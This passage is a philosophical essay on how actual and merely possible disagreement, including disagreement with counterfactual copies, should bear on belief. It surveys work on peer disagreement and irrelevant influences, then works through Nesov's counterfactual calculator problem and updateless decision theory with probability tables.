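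Katja Grace reaches a similar result in *Agreement on anthropics*. Grace imagines people of types A and B, whose reference class is only their own type. In one world every A meets a B, and in another only a quarter of the A's do, while every B meets an A in both. Everyone at first thinks the two worlds equally likely. An A who meets a B then thinks the first world four times as likely as the second. The B expected to meet an A in either world, so still thinks them equally likely. Under self-indication, both weight the worlds by the number of such meetings, so they agree.

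The same narrow classes would give a strange result in the telephone case, because you and your copy would each adopt the answer the other saw and still disagree. If you counted yourself only among copies who saw "even", your display would give you no evidence about Q, but the call would be 99 times as likely if Q is odd. You would therefore end up 99% sure that Q is odd, while your copy, counting only those who saw "odd", would end up 99% sure that Q is even.

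Some people accept lasting disagreement. A reader of Grace's post describes a coin toss in which tails makes a clone of you in a second room and heads does nothing. A friend picks one of the two rooms at random and finds you there. Your friend should think heads has a probability of 1/3, because they were twice as likely to find someone after tails. The reader holds that you should stay at 1/2, because your friend was equally likely to pick *your* room either way. In 1,000 tosses, you would meet your friend about 500 times, half of them after heads. Your friend would find somebody about 750 times, a third of them after heads. The reader concludes that you and your friend are assigning probabilities to different events.

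*Sleeping Beauty*, a LessWrong post, defends such disagreements as a consequence of "halfer" views about the puzzle it is named after. In that puzzle, a sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the other waking. Halfers say that the sleeper's credence in heads should be 1/2 on waking, and thirders say 1/3, the answer that self-indication gives. The dispute continues. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that if the sleeper has been dreaming, waking up is evidence that should push the credence below 1/2. Caie notes that thirders can accept that people who meet his stronger condition may always agree, while halfers cannot. In these cases the coin affects how many of you there are, or how often you wake. In the calculator example, Q doesn't affect how many copies there are, so halfers and thirders can both accept 1/2 for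 the telephone call.

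## Disagreement that is merely possible

Philosophers who study disagreement encountered much the same problem as Nesov without imagining a predictor. They ask what you should do when an *epistemic peer* disagrees with you, meaning somebody who knows the relevant evidence and arguments as well as you do and is just as intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. On *conciliatory* views, you should move toward your peer's opinion, as many people would if they got different answers when splitting a restaurant bill. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) defends a strong version, the *equal weight view*, on which a peer's conclusion counts for as much as your own. On *steadfast* views, you can reasonably keep your belief if you weighed the evidence properly.

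If actual peers can give you a reason to change your mind, perhaps peers who might have existed can too. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* points out that whether you have any peers is a matter of chance, and asks whether someone without any should suspend belief because some of the peers they might have had would have disagreed. But a peer could have disagreed with you about almost anything, so if every possible dissenter counted, you could believe almost nothing.

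### Dissent that happens not to exist

Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) argues that whether dissenters exist can be an accident with no bearing on who is right. For example, a tyrant might have killed everyone who would have disagreed with you. Nobody would take the resulting consensus as a sign that the survivors had the better arguments.

Kelly then supposes that philosophers are evenly split over Newcomb's problem, and imagines different ways for the split to end. Someone might find an argument that converts everybody on one side, or a tyrant might kill all the one-boxers. Or there might be a world where people know the same arguments we do and have brains that work like ours, but everyone who has studied the problem happens to have been persuaded by the case for one-boxing. A student in that world reads every argument on both sides but never meets a two-boxer,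 while in our world half the people she met would be two-boxers. Kelly finds it extremely dubious that she should reach different conclusions in the two worlds, since she has the same arguments in both.

Kelly concludes from this that neither actual nor possible dissent matters in itself, though you could instead take it as a reason to count both. Possible dissent threatens your belief only if the dissenters could have good reasons, so the possibility that an insane person might disagree with you is no threat. You can judge those reasons without any dissenters. Kelly notes that hardly any philosopher really doubts that other people have minds, yet nobody treats this as an objection to the arguments for doubt. On his view, actual dissenters are useful mainly because they make you notice how strong the other side's case is.

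The student's position is less clear than Kelly suggests. Kelly chose the unanimous world because it is unanimous, so we learn nothing from the fact that such a world is possible. The student, however, lives there and had no guarantee of finding agreement. If a hundred philosophers were each equally likely to favor either answer and decided independently, the chance that all of them favored one-boxing would be less than one in 10^30. Their unanimity is therefore good evidence of a common cause, which might be a better argument or a shared bias. To learn anything from our divided world, the student would need a predictor to tell her about it and some idea of why the predictor had picked it, whereas Kelly suggests that she could simply look at it.

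Kelly also argues that counting a peer's opinion may mean counting the same evidence twice. An insurance company charges teenagers more because they tend to drive recklessly, but if it knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove, it would have no need to consider the driver's age. Similarly, once you have examined all the evidence behind your peer's opinion, the opinion itself may add nothing. Kelly doesn't regard this as decisive. He adds that even if opinions do count, yours and your peer's cancel out, and the original evidence still favors whichever side it favored before. But you can find out which side that is only by using your own judgment, which your peer disputes.

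All of this is consistent with the calculator result. The peers Kelly discusses have the same evidence and judge it differently, whereas you and your copy have read different displays. Kelly agrees that you should give weight to another person's belief when it stands in for evidence you lack. A steadfast philosopher can therefore accept that your credence should fall to 1/2 when a randomly drawn copy disagrees. The dispute between steadfast and conciliatory views would arise if you and your copy had read the same smudged printout and disagreed about what it showed.

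Both views are awkward for their supporters. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, it seems that conciliationists should give up their view when they meet a peer committed to the steadfast one. Kelly admits he finds it unsettling that many of his peers reject his view, although he doesn't think their rejection is a reason to doubt it.

### How easily opinion could have gone the other way

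Carey and Matheson, in *How Skeptical Is the Equal Weight View?*, consider whether possible dissenters force anyone who accepts the view to suspend judgment about nearly everything. The worry is strongest for whole communities. For almost any claim our experts accept, there is a possible world where as many equally competent experts reject it. Across all possible worlds there are presumably infinitely many peers on each side, so giving everyone equal weight seems to leave you undecided even about whether 1 + 1 = 2.

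Carey and Matheson answer that only actual disagreement is evidence of a mistake, a point Carey argued at greater length in 2011. Reliable people usually agree, so when two of them disagree, you have reason to think that at least one has misjudged the evidence. The mere possibility of disagreement gives you no such reason.

This answers the argument from infinite numbers. There may also be infinitely many worlds in which your calculator errs, but they still have only 1% of the weight. However, the distinction between actual and possible disagreement is the wrong one to draw. If actual disagreement is informative because reliable people seldom disagree, then so is disagreement with a possible peer whom Omega drew at random, since in both cases you could have expected agreement and didn't get it.

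Carey and Matheson make an exception for disagreement in *nearby* worlds, those that could easily have been actual. Their example is the dispute over whether free will is compatible with determinism. Suppose the majority of experts had repeatedly switched sides while the arguments stayed the same. You would have good reason to think today's majority could easily have held the opposite view. They compare expert opinion in such a case to a measuring device whose readings don't track what the evidence supports.

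The exception is narrow. It doesn't cover possible communities of experts who believe that the Sun goes around the Earth, because those experts are less competent than ours, use different methods, or ignore the evidence. A public controversy isn't enough for the exception to apply either. Some people believe that childhood vaccines cause autism, but we have no reason to think that the experts could easily have agreed with them on the same evidence.

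Learning that experts disagree in nearby worlds can make their actual consensus less trustworthy, but learning how their opinions are split across those worlds can still show you which side is right. Suppose your only evidence for a claim is that the experts accept it, and you think they are right about such things 99% of the time. If you learn that they reach the truth on this question in only 60% of nearby worlds, your credence should fall from 0.99 to 0.60. If you also learn that they accept the claim in 60% of nearby worlds and reject it in the other 40%, you can infer that the claim is true, because the worlds where they accept it must be the 60% where they are right.

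### A warehouse of biased coins

Zach Barnett and Han Li offer a more general account in *Conciliationism and merely possible disagreement*. They start from two cases that conciliationists seem to need to treat differently. In *Evil Tyrant*, a ruler who can foresee what people will believe executes all 1,000 people who would have come to believe a claim P. The 1,000 survivors believe that P is false. Barnett and Li think the survivors should be worried, even though nobody alive disagrees with them. In *Bare Possibility*, you believe P and realize that a peer could have believed the opposite, which shouldn't worry you. Neither case contains actual disagreement, so a conciliationist has to find some other difference between them.

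Barnett and Li imagine a warehouse of a million coins. Each coin has P on one side and not-P on the other, and is biased toward landing with the true side up. You can flip each coin only once. You flip one and it lands on P, which is some evidence for P. You can get more evidence by flipping other coins.

Suppose a tyrant vaporizes in midair every coin that is about to land on not-P. Although you never see a coin land that way, once you know what the tyrant did, each vaporized coin is as much evidence as if it had landed. But you learn nothing about how a new coin is likely to land from realizing that it *could* land on not-P.

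Actual coins can be uninformative too. Suppose your friend Nina searches the warehouse for coins that landed on not-P and returns with the locations of a hundred. She could have found that many even if the vast majority of the coins had landed on P. The same applies to people. Suppose you take a math test with a million peers, all of whom get such questions right 90% of the time, and you ask the teacher whether anybody disagreed with your answer to question 17. She says yes and lists a hundred people who did. Barnett and Li say that you needn't worry. You should worry if you had instead asked the person sitting next to you and heard a different answer.

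They explain all these verdicts with one constraint on how you come to hear of an opinion. A procedure for selecting opinions is good to the extent that

**P(a peer believes P, given that the procedure selected that peer) ≈ P(a peer believes P).**

Nina's procedure fails because a coin on her list is certain to have landed on not-P. Bare Possibility fails for the same reason, since you arrived at the other opinion by taking the opposite of your own. In Evil Tyrant, a survey of the living also fails, because the tyrant made sure that every living person rejects P. You can correct for this by including what the dead would have believed. The constraint therefore cuts across the distinction between actual and possible disagreement:

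| | Selection doesn't favor either opinion | Selection guarantees dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Merely possible dissent | Evil Tyrant, if you count the dead as well as the living | Bare Possibility |
| Actual dissent | The person in the next seat | The teacher's list |

The right-hand column corresponds to the contrast rule, and the left-hand column includes the random rule but is wider. Barnett and Li deny that a sample has to be random. If nobody has sorted the coins, you can learn as much from the hundred nearest the door as from a hundred drawn by lot, because a coin's distance from the door is unrelated to how it fell. Statisticians call the coins nearest the door a *convenience sample*. Conciliationists need to allow such samples, since we hear from colleagues, friends and whoever is sitting nearby, and hardly ever from peers drawn by lot.

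The coins needn't be fully independent, either. In one of their examples, the first coin is right with probability 0.75, and each later coin is right with probability 0.9 if the one before it was right and 0.6 if it was wrong. The majority of three coins is then right with probability 0.855. Part of the improvement over 0.75 comes from the later coins being individually more reliable than the first. If the three coins had the same individual reliabilities but were independent, their majority would be right with probability 0.905, so this dependence reduces the sample's usefulness but doesn't eliminate it.

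### Testing the constraint

Bayes' rule gives the same result as Barnett and Li for the person in the next seat. If you had no view beforehand, your own answer makes you 90% sure, and your neighbor's opposing answer cancels that evidence, as a random copy's display does.

It also gives the same answer as they do about the list of a hundred, but only because there are a million peers. Suppose their errors are independent and the teacher planned to list a hundred dissenters if she could find that many. About 100,000 of your peers disagree with you if you are right, and about 900,000 if you are wrong. She can fill her list either way, so your credence stays at 0.90.

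Now suppose that you have only 110 peers. If you are right, about 11 of them should disagree with you, and the chance that at least a hundred do is less than one in 10^86. If you are wrong, that chance is about 45%. The same list from the same teacher now makes it practically certain that you made a mistake.

| Number of peers | Chance of at least 100 dissenters if you are right | Your credence after seeing the list |
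|---|---|---|
| 110 | less than one in 10^86 | practically 0 |
| 800 | 1.3% | 0.10 |
| 900 | 15% | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 52% | 0.82 |
| 2,000 | practically 100% | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 0.90 |

The teacher looked only for dissenters in every row, so the constraint always fails. The list is still decisive in the first row, though it is worthless in the last two. The fact that there were a hundred dissenters to find is informative if that is more than you would expect if you were right, even though you learn nothing from any particular name.

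Evil Tyrant works the same way. The tyrant chose his victims because they would have believed P, so they were as carefully picked as the coins on Nina's list. They matter because you know that he executed 1,000 people and only 1,000 survived. If he had executed 1,000 and spared 999,000, the survivors could be confident that they were right.

Barnett and Li say in their abstract that an opinion lacks epistemic significance if it wasn't selected in accordance with their constraint. The case of the 110 peers refutes this claim if it is taken literally. In a footnote, though, they claim only that a sample must satisfy the constraint to be significant *as peer disagreement*, and they accept that other samples can matter for other reasons, as with coins that have an even stronger bias toward the truth. The list from 110 peers fits this narrower claim. You can draw a conclusion from its length,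 but you can't treat it as a hundred separate votes against you, as you could if you had asked a hundred people at random. They could also say that you learn nearly everything about the whole group from a hundred names out of 110, and that the whole group is a fair sample. The example therefore limits their claim but doesn't undermine their treatment of the original cases.

A different problem is that the constraint is too weak if "probability" means your confidence. Barnett and Li sometimes explain it this way, saying that learning that a coin is in the sample shouldn't change how confident you are that it landed on P. You are 90% sure of your answer, so you should expect an arbitrary peer to disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. Suppose the teacher rolls dice and shows you a dissenter 18% of the time and someone who agrees with you 82% of the time, whatever the right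 answer is. Your confidence that the person she shows you will disagree is still 18%, so the constraint holds, even though you learn nothing about the right answer from her choice.

Elsewhere they explain the constraint in terms of the coins' actual bias, which avoids the problem. The selected opinions must then include dissenters 10% of the time if you are right and 90% of the time if you are wrong. The person in the next seat meets this requirement, but the teacher with the dice does not.

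### Whether people in different worlds can disagree

Moruzzi and Volpe (2019), in *Interworld Disagreement*, question whether people in different possible worlds can disagree. In one example they discuss, Jane, in our world, says that Mars has two moons, and June, in another world, denies it. If Mars has three moons in June's world, both are right, and it would be odd to say that they disagree.

Moruzzi and Volpe go further and argue that even when two such beliefs can't both be accurate, the believers don't disagree in any ordinary sense, because disagreement requires two people in the same world. Suppose a man proposes to the person he loves most. If he had loved himself most, he still couldn't have proposed to himself. Moruzzi and Volpe think it makes just as little sense to say you might have disagreed with your own actual belief.

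Moruzzi and Volpe cite Barnett and Li, but remark that philosophers discussing conciliationism usually have in mind disagreement with a proposition or within a single world. Their conclusion makes no difference to the calculations. How a vaporized coin would have landed is still evidence, even though the coin doesn't disagree with anybody. If they are right, you should say that your copy's display is evidence against your belief, not that your copy disagrees with you.

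The case of Jane and June is still a reminder that the fact in question has to be the same in both worlds, as it is with the coin in the box.

### The self who went to Harvard

A convenience sample of coins is safe only if nobody has sorted them, and people are often already sorted into groups with similar views. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. An analytic truth, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is supposed to be true because of the meaning of its words alone. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which disturbed him because going to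 Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses this example to ask when such a discovery should change your mind. An irrelevant influence on your belief is anything that has affected it but doesn't bear on whether it is true. Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen.

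Cohen nearly went to Harvard instead of Oxford, and he thought the two schools were equally good. So he didn't pick his other self for what that self would believe. Suppose each school independently leads its students to the right view 80% of the time. Before thinking about Harvard, Cohen should be 80% sure of what he learned at Oxford. When he finds that Harvard would have taught him the opposite, the evidence from the two schools cancels out and he should return to 50%. The number of Harvard graduates makes no difference if they all got their view from the same teachers.

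If Cohen had instead gone through a list of 49 other universities until he found one that would have made him reject the distinction, he should have stayed at 0.80. With 49 to choose from, he would almost certainly have found one even if the distinction was sound. People who tell you that you would believe something else if you had grown up elsewhere have often done this kind of search, by thinking of a place where people disagree with you and then imagining you there.

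White considers a variant in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that if it did, they would reject the distinction. As Vavova reports, White accepts that this undermines Cohen's belief. The imaginary students are like the vaporized coins, since Cohen has evidence of what they would have concluded and didn't invent them to have someone to disagree with. White argues that any threat from irrelevant influences is really a threat from disagreement. Vavova replies that the two may occur together without one explaining the other. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone in the same way, nobody would disagree, but you would still have a reason to doubt your beliefs.

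### Possible error and probable error

Vavova's own proposal is the *Good Independent Reason Principle*, which doesn't mention disagreement. Under this principle, if you have "good independent reason to think that you are mistaken" about a claim, you must revise your confidence in it to a matching degree, as far as you can. "Independent" means the reason can't rest on the claim itself or on your evidence and arguments for it. "Mistaken" covers being irrational, unreliable or overconfident as well as believing something false.

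In Vavova's main example, you watch a short video and then read data that convince you pet therapy works for elderly patients. The experimenters later tell you that the video contained hidden cues for half of the participants, and that everyone who saw the cues was persuaded. They can't say which group you were in. It would be circular to reply that pet therapy does work, so luckily you must have read the data correctly, because that reply relies on the belief in question.

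Suppose you started with no opinion, and half the participants saw cues that make people believe in the therapy whatever the data show. The other half judge the data correctly 90% of the time. If the therapy works, you would come to believe in it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Your credence should therefore drop from 0.90 to about 0.63. If only 30% of the participants had seen the cues, it would drop to about 0.72.

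The experimenter could in principle have been misled by hidden cues too, but has no particular reason to think so. Vavova makes the same point with a more extreme pair of cases. If a friend remarks over coffee that you might both be brains in vats, you have learned nothing. If the friend confesses to tossing a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, the chance that your experiences are misleading rises to about a half.

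The contrast and random rules differ in the same way. A disagreeing copy that Omega searched for shows only that your calculator might be wrong, whereas one drawn at random makes your calculator as likely to be wrong as right. You can work this out without assuming that your own display is correct. Vavova's principle gives the right answer in both cases, but it doesn't replace the calculation, because whether you have a good reason to think you are mistaken depends on how Omega chose the copy.

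A stricter principle would require you to revise whenever you lack independent reason to think that you are *not* mistaken. White objects that this leads to a very general skepticism, and concludes that relying on your own reasoning from within must sometimes be legitimate. According to Vavova, White and an unpublished paper by Elga consider only principles of this stricter kind. Vavova thinks the weaker principle avoids the skepticism without letting people vouch for their own reliability. If everything Cohen believed rested on the analytic/synthetic distinction, setting it aside would leave him no way to judge his reliability. The stricter principle would then require him to give up his belief, but Vavova's would not.

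One could also resist the worry by saying that the same evidence can rationally support more than one conclusion. Cohen could then admit that he would have believed the opposite at Harvard without conceding that either belief is irrational. Vavova answers that he might still have violated his own standards, for instance because of wishful thinking or a charismatic teacher, and that his history could be evidence of this. His history could also reassure him. If Harvard's teachers had been far more charismatic than Oxford's, he would have had an independent reason to trust his Oxford education more.

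### A different evolutionary history

Some philosophers apply this reasoning to morality as a whole. Darwin suggested that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. These philosophers use examples like this to argue that if our species had evolved differently, we would have had different moral beliefs, and that this possible disagreement undermines our actual moral beliefs. They are arguing against the view that moral truths are objective and so don't depend on what anyone believes.

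Klenk (2018), in *Evolution and Moral Disagreement*, presents a dilemma for appeals to merely possible disagreement. In scenarios close to our own, evolution would have left us with many of the same moral beliefs, so disagreement wouldn't extend to all of them. In remote scenarios, disagreement could extend to everything, but the creatures who disagreed with us would not be our epistemic peers. Klenk counts someone as a peer if they have the same evidence as you and handle it equally well, or, on a looser definition, if they are just as likely to be right.

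Another problem is that Darwin picked hive bees because their way of life would produce a shockingly different morality. We already knew that some imaginable species would disagree with us, so the bees are no more informative than a copy Omega found by searching for one who disagrees. To get evidence from other evolutionary histories, we would need some idea of how probable each one was and what morality it would have produced.

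Even a fair draw might give us no evidence about which moral beliefs are true. Klenk notes that nearly everyone in this debate accepts that objective moral truths played no causal part in the evolution of our moral beliefs. Suppose nothing else connects the beliefs to the truths either. A randomly chosen species would then be just as likely to approve of killing brothers whether or not such killing is wrong, so its opinion would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Our own moral intuitions would also have a likelihood ratio of 1, so we would have a reason to doubt them before hearing from any other species. Vavova remarks that evolution might have stopped at slugs, leaving no one to disagree with us, and that this wouldn't remove the worry.

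## Choosing on behalf of a counterfactual copy

You have seen "even" and are 99% sure that Q is even. Nesov's own question was which answer you should tell Omega to write on the test sheet of the copy who saw "odd".

This works without any communication between the worlds. Nesov made this point to a reader who thought Omega would need to know in advance what the calculator was going to show. In a world with an "odd" display, Omega only has to work out what you would have said if you had seen "even", and write that down. Your answer is therefore an instruction for worlds you are not in. Suppose for now that Omega puts the question to you in every world with an "even" display and carries out your instruction in every world with an "odd" one.

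### "Even" or "odd"

Nisan and MC_Escherichia, two commenters in the 2011 discussion, argued for answering "even" because Q is the same number in both worlds and your display is evidence that the copy's calculator made a mistake.

shokwave argued for "odd", and Nesov took the same side. shokwave listed the kinds of world there could be and crossed out those that don't fit Omega's description. In a world with an "odd" display, either Q is even and the calculator is wrong, or Q is odd and the calculator is right. Before the test, the second kind had 99 times the weight of the first, so "odd" is the right answer in 99% of the worlds where Omega will follow your instruction.

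Nisan's argument relies on your own display, not on how many worlds show "odd", while shokwave's accounts for those worlds but doesn't use your display. To decide between them, you need a reason to count your display as evidence here or to leave it out.

### Scoring the two policies

Tyrrell McAllister evaluated the choice from the point before the calculator shows anything, asking what share of all the sheets would end up correct. Under both policies, you write "even" on your own sheet when you see "even", so they differ only in what is written on the sheets in "odd" worlds.

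| Case | Probability | Sheet if you tell Omega "even" | Sheet if you tell Omega "odd" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q even, display "even" | 0.495 | right | right |
| Q even, display "odd" | 0.005 | right | wrong |
| Q odd, display "even" | 0.005 | wrong | wrong |
| Q odd, display "odd" | 0.495 | wrong | right |
| **Share of sheets that are right** | | **0.50** | **0.99** |

Telling Omega "even" puts "even" on every sheet in every world, whatever the calculator displays. Telling Omega "odd" makes each sheet match the display in its own world. One reader said it would feel even better to let the copy choose the answer, which has the same result as telling Omega "odd".

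McAllister's calculation is an example of *updateless reasoning*, in which you choose the policy that looks best by the probabilities you held before you observed anything, and then follow it. A policy is a complete plan that gives an action for each thing you might observe. *UDT corresponds to something more mysterious*, a LessWrong comment thread about updateless decision theory (UDT), summarizes the theory as finding the best strategy and then following it. Despite the name, an updateless person still reacts to the display and writes "even" after seeing "even", but they compare plans using the probabilities they held before seeing it.

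When Nesov posted the problem, he knew the updateless answer but wasn't satisfied with it. On that analysis, a calculator reading is knowledge only in the sense that you should bet a certain way. Nesov thought this left out the obvious point that after looking at the display, you seem to *know* the answer.

### Being 99% sure of "even" and asking for "odd"

You can ask for "odd" and still keep your credence of 0.99. Suppose that before the test you left sealed instructions with a friend, to be opened only if the display showed "odd". You would write "odd" in them. Later you see "even" and become 99% sure that Q is even. That gives you a good reason to bet on "even" in your own world, but you might not want to change the instructions, since they apply only where the display shows "odd".

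Asking for "odd" is uncomfortable because you are 99% sure it is the wrong answer. You can be content with it only if you also care about how much of the pool your instruction affects. The instruction spoils the sheets in the 1% of worlds where the calculator erred if Q is even, but protects them in the 99% where it was right if Q is odd.

The table below gives the expected share of worlds in which Omega writes a correct answer on the copy's sheet, under three ways of weighing the choice. The first treats the copy's world as a single world and ignores the pool.

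| How you weigh the choice | You say "even" | You say "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| One sheet, with a credence of 0.99 that Q is even | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All "odd" worlds by weight, with a credence of 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 |
| All "odd" worlds by weight, with your original credence of 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 |

The middle row is a tie. One reader described the choice in these terms, as a 99% chance of doing better in 1% of the worlds against a 1% chance of doing worse in 99% of them, and chose "odd" out of dislike of risk. "Odd" clearly wins only if you compare the policies by your original credence.

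With the 100 real copies from the earlier example, you can get the same result without setting your display aside. Suppose Omega consults everyone who saw "even". If Q is even, 99 of you give an order about one sheet, and if Q is odd, you alone give an order about 99 sheets. The tie comes from taking full credit in both cases, which counts the one rescued sheet 99 times. If you share the credit with everyone who gave the same order, saying "even" rescues an expected 0.99 × 1/99 = 0.01 sheets, while saying "odd" protects an expected 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 sheets. The ratio is 99 to 1 in favor of "odd", as in the bottom row.

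You also get that ratio if Omega consults exactly one copy who saw "even". Omega's visit then lowers your credence that Q is even to 1/2, and your decision affects one sheet if Q is even and 99 if it is odd.

### How Omega decides whom to ask

These conclusions depend on the rules Omega follows. The commenter nshepperd listed several possible rules and judged each from the point of view you have before using the calculator. Under one of them, Omega tends to ask only if the calculator was right. You should then name the answer you saw if that tendency is strong enough, which nshepperd put at *p* > 0.99.

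The 100 copies show where this number comes from. Let *p* be the probability that Omega consults copies whose calculators were right, and suppose that otherwise it consults the one whose calculator was wrong. Whoever it consults decides what goes on the sheets of those with the opposite display. If everyone names the opposite of what they saw, nothing changes and 99 sheets are right. If everyone names what they saw, the result depends on whom Omega asked. A copy with a working calculator corrects the one bad sheet, for a gain of 1. The copy with the faulty calculator ruins 99 good ones. Naming what you saw is therefore better only if

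***p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 99,**

which means that *p* is above 0.99. An Omega that is 95% likely to consult the right people isn't reliable enough, because a single wrong order does 99 times as much damage as a right one does good.

FAWS proposed a variant that falls exactly on the threshold. Omega visits one copy at random and overwrites the others on that copy's instructions. A random copy has a working calculator 99% of the time, so *p* is 0.99 and the two policies do equally well on average:

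| Policy | Correct sheets out of 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Name the answer you saw | 100 with probability 0.99, or 0 with probability 0.01 | 99 |
| Name the opposite answer | always 99 | 99 |

If you care only about the number of correct sheets, you should be indifferent. Any single copy also has a 99% chance of passing under either policy. The policies differ in whether the copies all fail together. A teacher who needs at least one student to pass should prefer the second policy, and one who gets a prize only if the whole class passes should prefer the first.

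prase made the problem symmetric. Omega now consults you whatever your display shows, and every sheet carries the answer chosen by somebody who saw the opposite display. There are four possible strategies:

| Your order after seeing "even" | Your order after seeing "odd" | Share of sheets that are right |
|---|---|---|
| "even" | "odd" | 0.01 |
| "odd" | "even" | 0.99 |
| "even" | "even" | 0.50 |
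| "odd" | "odd" | 0.50 |

The first strategy is to say what you believe. Everyone who follows it is 99% sure their answer is correct, but 99% of the sheets have the wrong answer.

In prase's version, you might want to name the opposite answer even if you care only about your own sheet, because your copy decides what goes on it and reasons as you do. One reader applied this to Nesov's problem, assuming that the copy makes the same choice for you as you make for it, but with "even" and "odd" swapped. On that assumption, you should say "odd" so that your own sheet says "even". This depends on treating your choice and your copy's as a single choice. Someone who thinks the copy's order is already settled will see no reason to prefer either answer for the sake of their own sheet.

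### Paying for a coin that landed the other way

*Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov's earlier problem, has the same structure, but there the updateless choice costs you money. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses you $100. In the test, your own sheet keeps its answer whatever you tell Omega, so a person who cares only about this world has no reason to prefer either reply, though they would have a reason to refuse the mugger.

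The usual decision theories also recommend refusing to pay, while updateless decision theory recommends paying. The entry on *Counterfactual Mugging* in LessWrong's old wiki explains that causal decision theory recommends refusing because it counts only what your choice can bring about. Evidential decision theory also counts what your choice would be a sign of, but you already know how the coin landed, so paying is no longer a sign of anything good.

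Nesov pointed out that someone who knew about the deal in advance could commit to paying. They could sign a contract with a third party to lose $1,000 if they ever refused Omega, so that paying $100 would be cheaper. You can't do this in his problem because you first hear of the deal after the coin toss. Nesov asked whether you should pay anyway.

One reader suggested an everyday equivalent. A company is selling the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery for $100 each, and one of them must win. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100. The reader thought you owed it to him because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others objected that you have a friendship with Bob to keep up and may want him to do the same again. There was also no sign that Bob would have kept the winnings if he had expected you not to pay. Without these features,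 it is much less obvious that you should pay, which suggests that the intuition that you owe Bob depends largely on them.

### Acting against what you know

Someone who sees "even" and asks for "odd" seems to be ignoring good evidence, and this objection is stronger when ignoring the evidence would be disastrous. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, retells a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. You must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand one will cover your living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left-hand one contains a live bomb. Omega, who is long dead, would have put the bomb there only if it had predicted that you would take the right-hand box, and it makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.

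Before Omega made its prediction, the best policy was to take the left-hand box, which would almost certainly spare you the cleaning and carried only a minuscule chance of burning to death. But now you can see the bomb. Under functional decision theory, which is closely related to updateless decision theory, you should still take the left-hand box. MacAskill regards this as a decisive objection, and Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a paper on the theory, called the recommendation insane.

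The post's reply is to stop calling the choice rational. Everybody agrees that committing beforehand would have been good, so you can now make one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. You then take the left-hand box, or pay the mugger, out of loyalty to your past self. You needn't believe that you are changing the past or helping people in other worlds. In the test-sheet case, you ask for "odd" because you would have left your friend those instructions.

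The remaining question is whether a decision theory is at fault if it can't get you to that outcome without a commitment. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) examines the principle that a theory's bad results don't count against it if they occur only for people who cannot bind themselves to a plan. The principle comes from discussion of puzzles such as *Satan's Apple*, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. No single piece determines whether she is expelled, so she accepts them all and ends up 9 worse off than if she had refused every one. If she had been able to bind herself, she could have stopped after a large finite number.

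Meacham thinks we should reject the principle. He also says that "binding" might mean either an extra option, like Nesov's contract, that takes you directly to the outcome of a plan, or the willpower to carry out whatever you have planned. Willpower doesn't help somebody who always follows standard decision theory. If their plan agrees with the theory at every step, they would have done the same without willpower, and if it doesn't, carrying it out means breaking with the theory. The general commitment in the forum post relies on willpower, and the post accepts this consequence, describing the subject as the study of how we should force our future selves to be irrational.

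The objection is weaker for the test sheet than for the bomb. You use what you know about Q wherever it affects your own world, and you would still stake $9 against $1 on "even". You leave it out only when choosing for people who don't have your evidence.

### Caring about sheets that don't exist

If the copy is merely counterfactual, nobody ever takes that test or gets a mark, so you might well ask why you should care how it would turn out.

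One reply uses a symmetric mugging, which works much like prase's version of the test. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. People who pay on behalf of their counterfactual selves always end up $9,900 ahead, while people who refuse always get nothing. The reader who proposed this could think of no case where someone who doesn't care about their counterfactual selves does better for certain, and took that as a sign that caring is more rational.

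The example doesn't prove that much. If you know you would decide the same way after either result, paying is good evidence that Omega will pay you in this world, and you can want that without caring about the other one. A critic suggested breaking the symmetry by asking for $200 after tails, so that paying in one case no longer guarantees paying in the other. This weakens the selfish reason to pay. In the original mugging you have no such reason, because you can't win anything by the time Omega asks for money.

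It is at least coherent to care about what would have happened. Statisticians have debated the same issue in cases without predictors. A doctor might think a patient's death after an operation is worse if the patient would have lived without it, even though the operation had the same result either way. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) gives axioms for preferences that depend on unrealized outcomes and concludes that such preferences form a coherent basis for decisions. It also cites Dawid and Senn, who called the approach "dangerously misguided" in 2023, and Sarvet and Stensrud, who objected that year that it bases public policy on a metaphysics nobody can verify.

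Coherence shows only that you *may* care about the copy's sheet. I know of no argument in this literature that someone who cares only about the actual world is making a mistake rather than having different values. Such a person can agree with McAllister's table and still not care about the answer to Nesov's question.

### Which starting point to use

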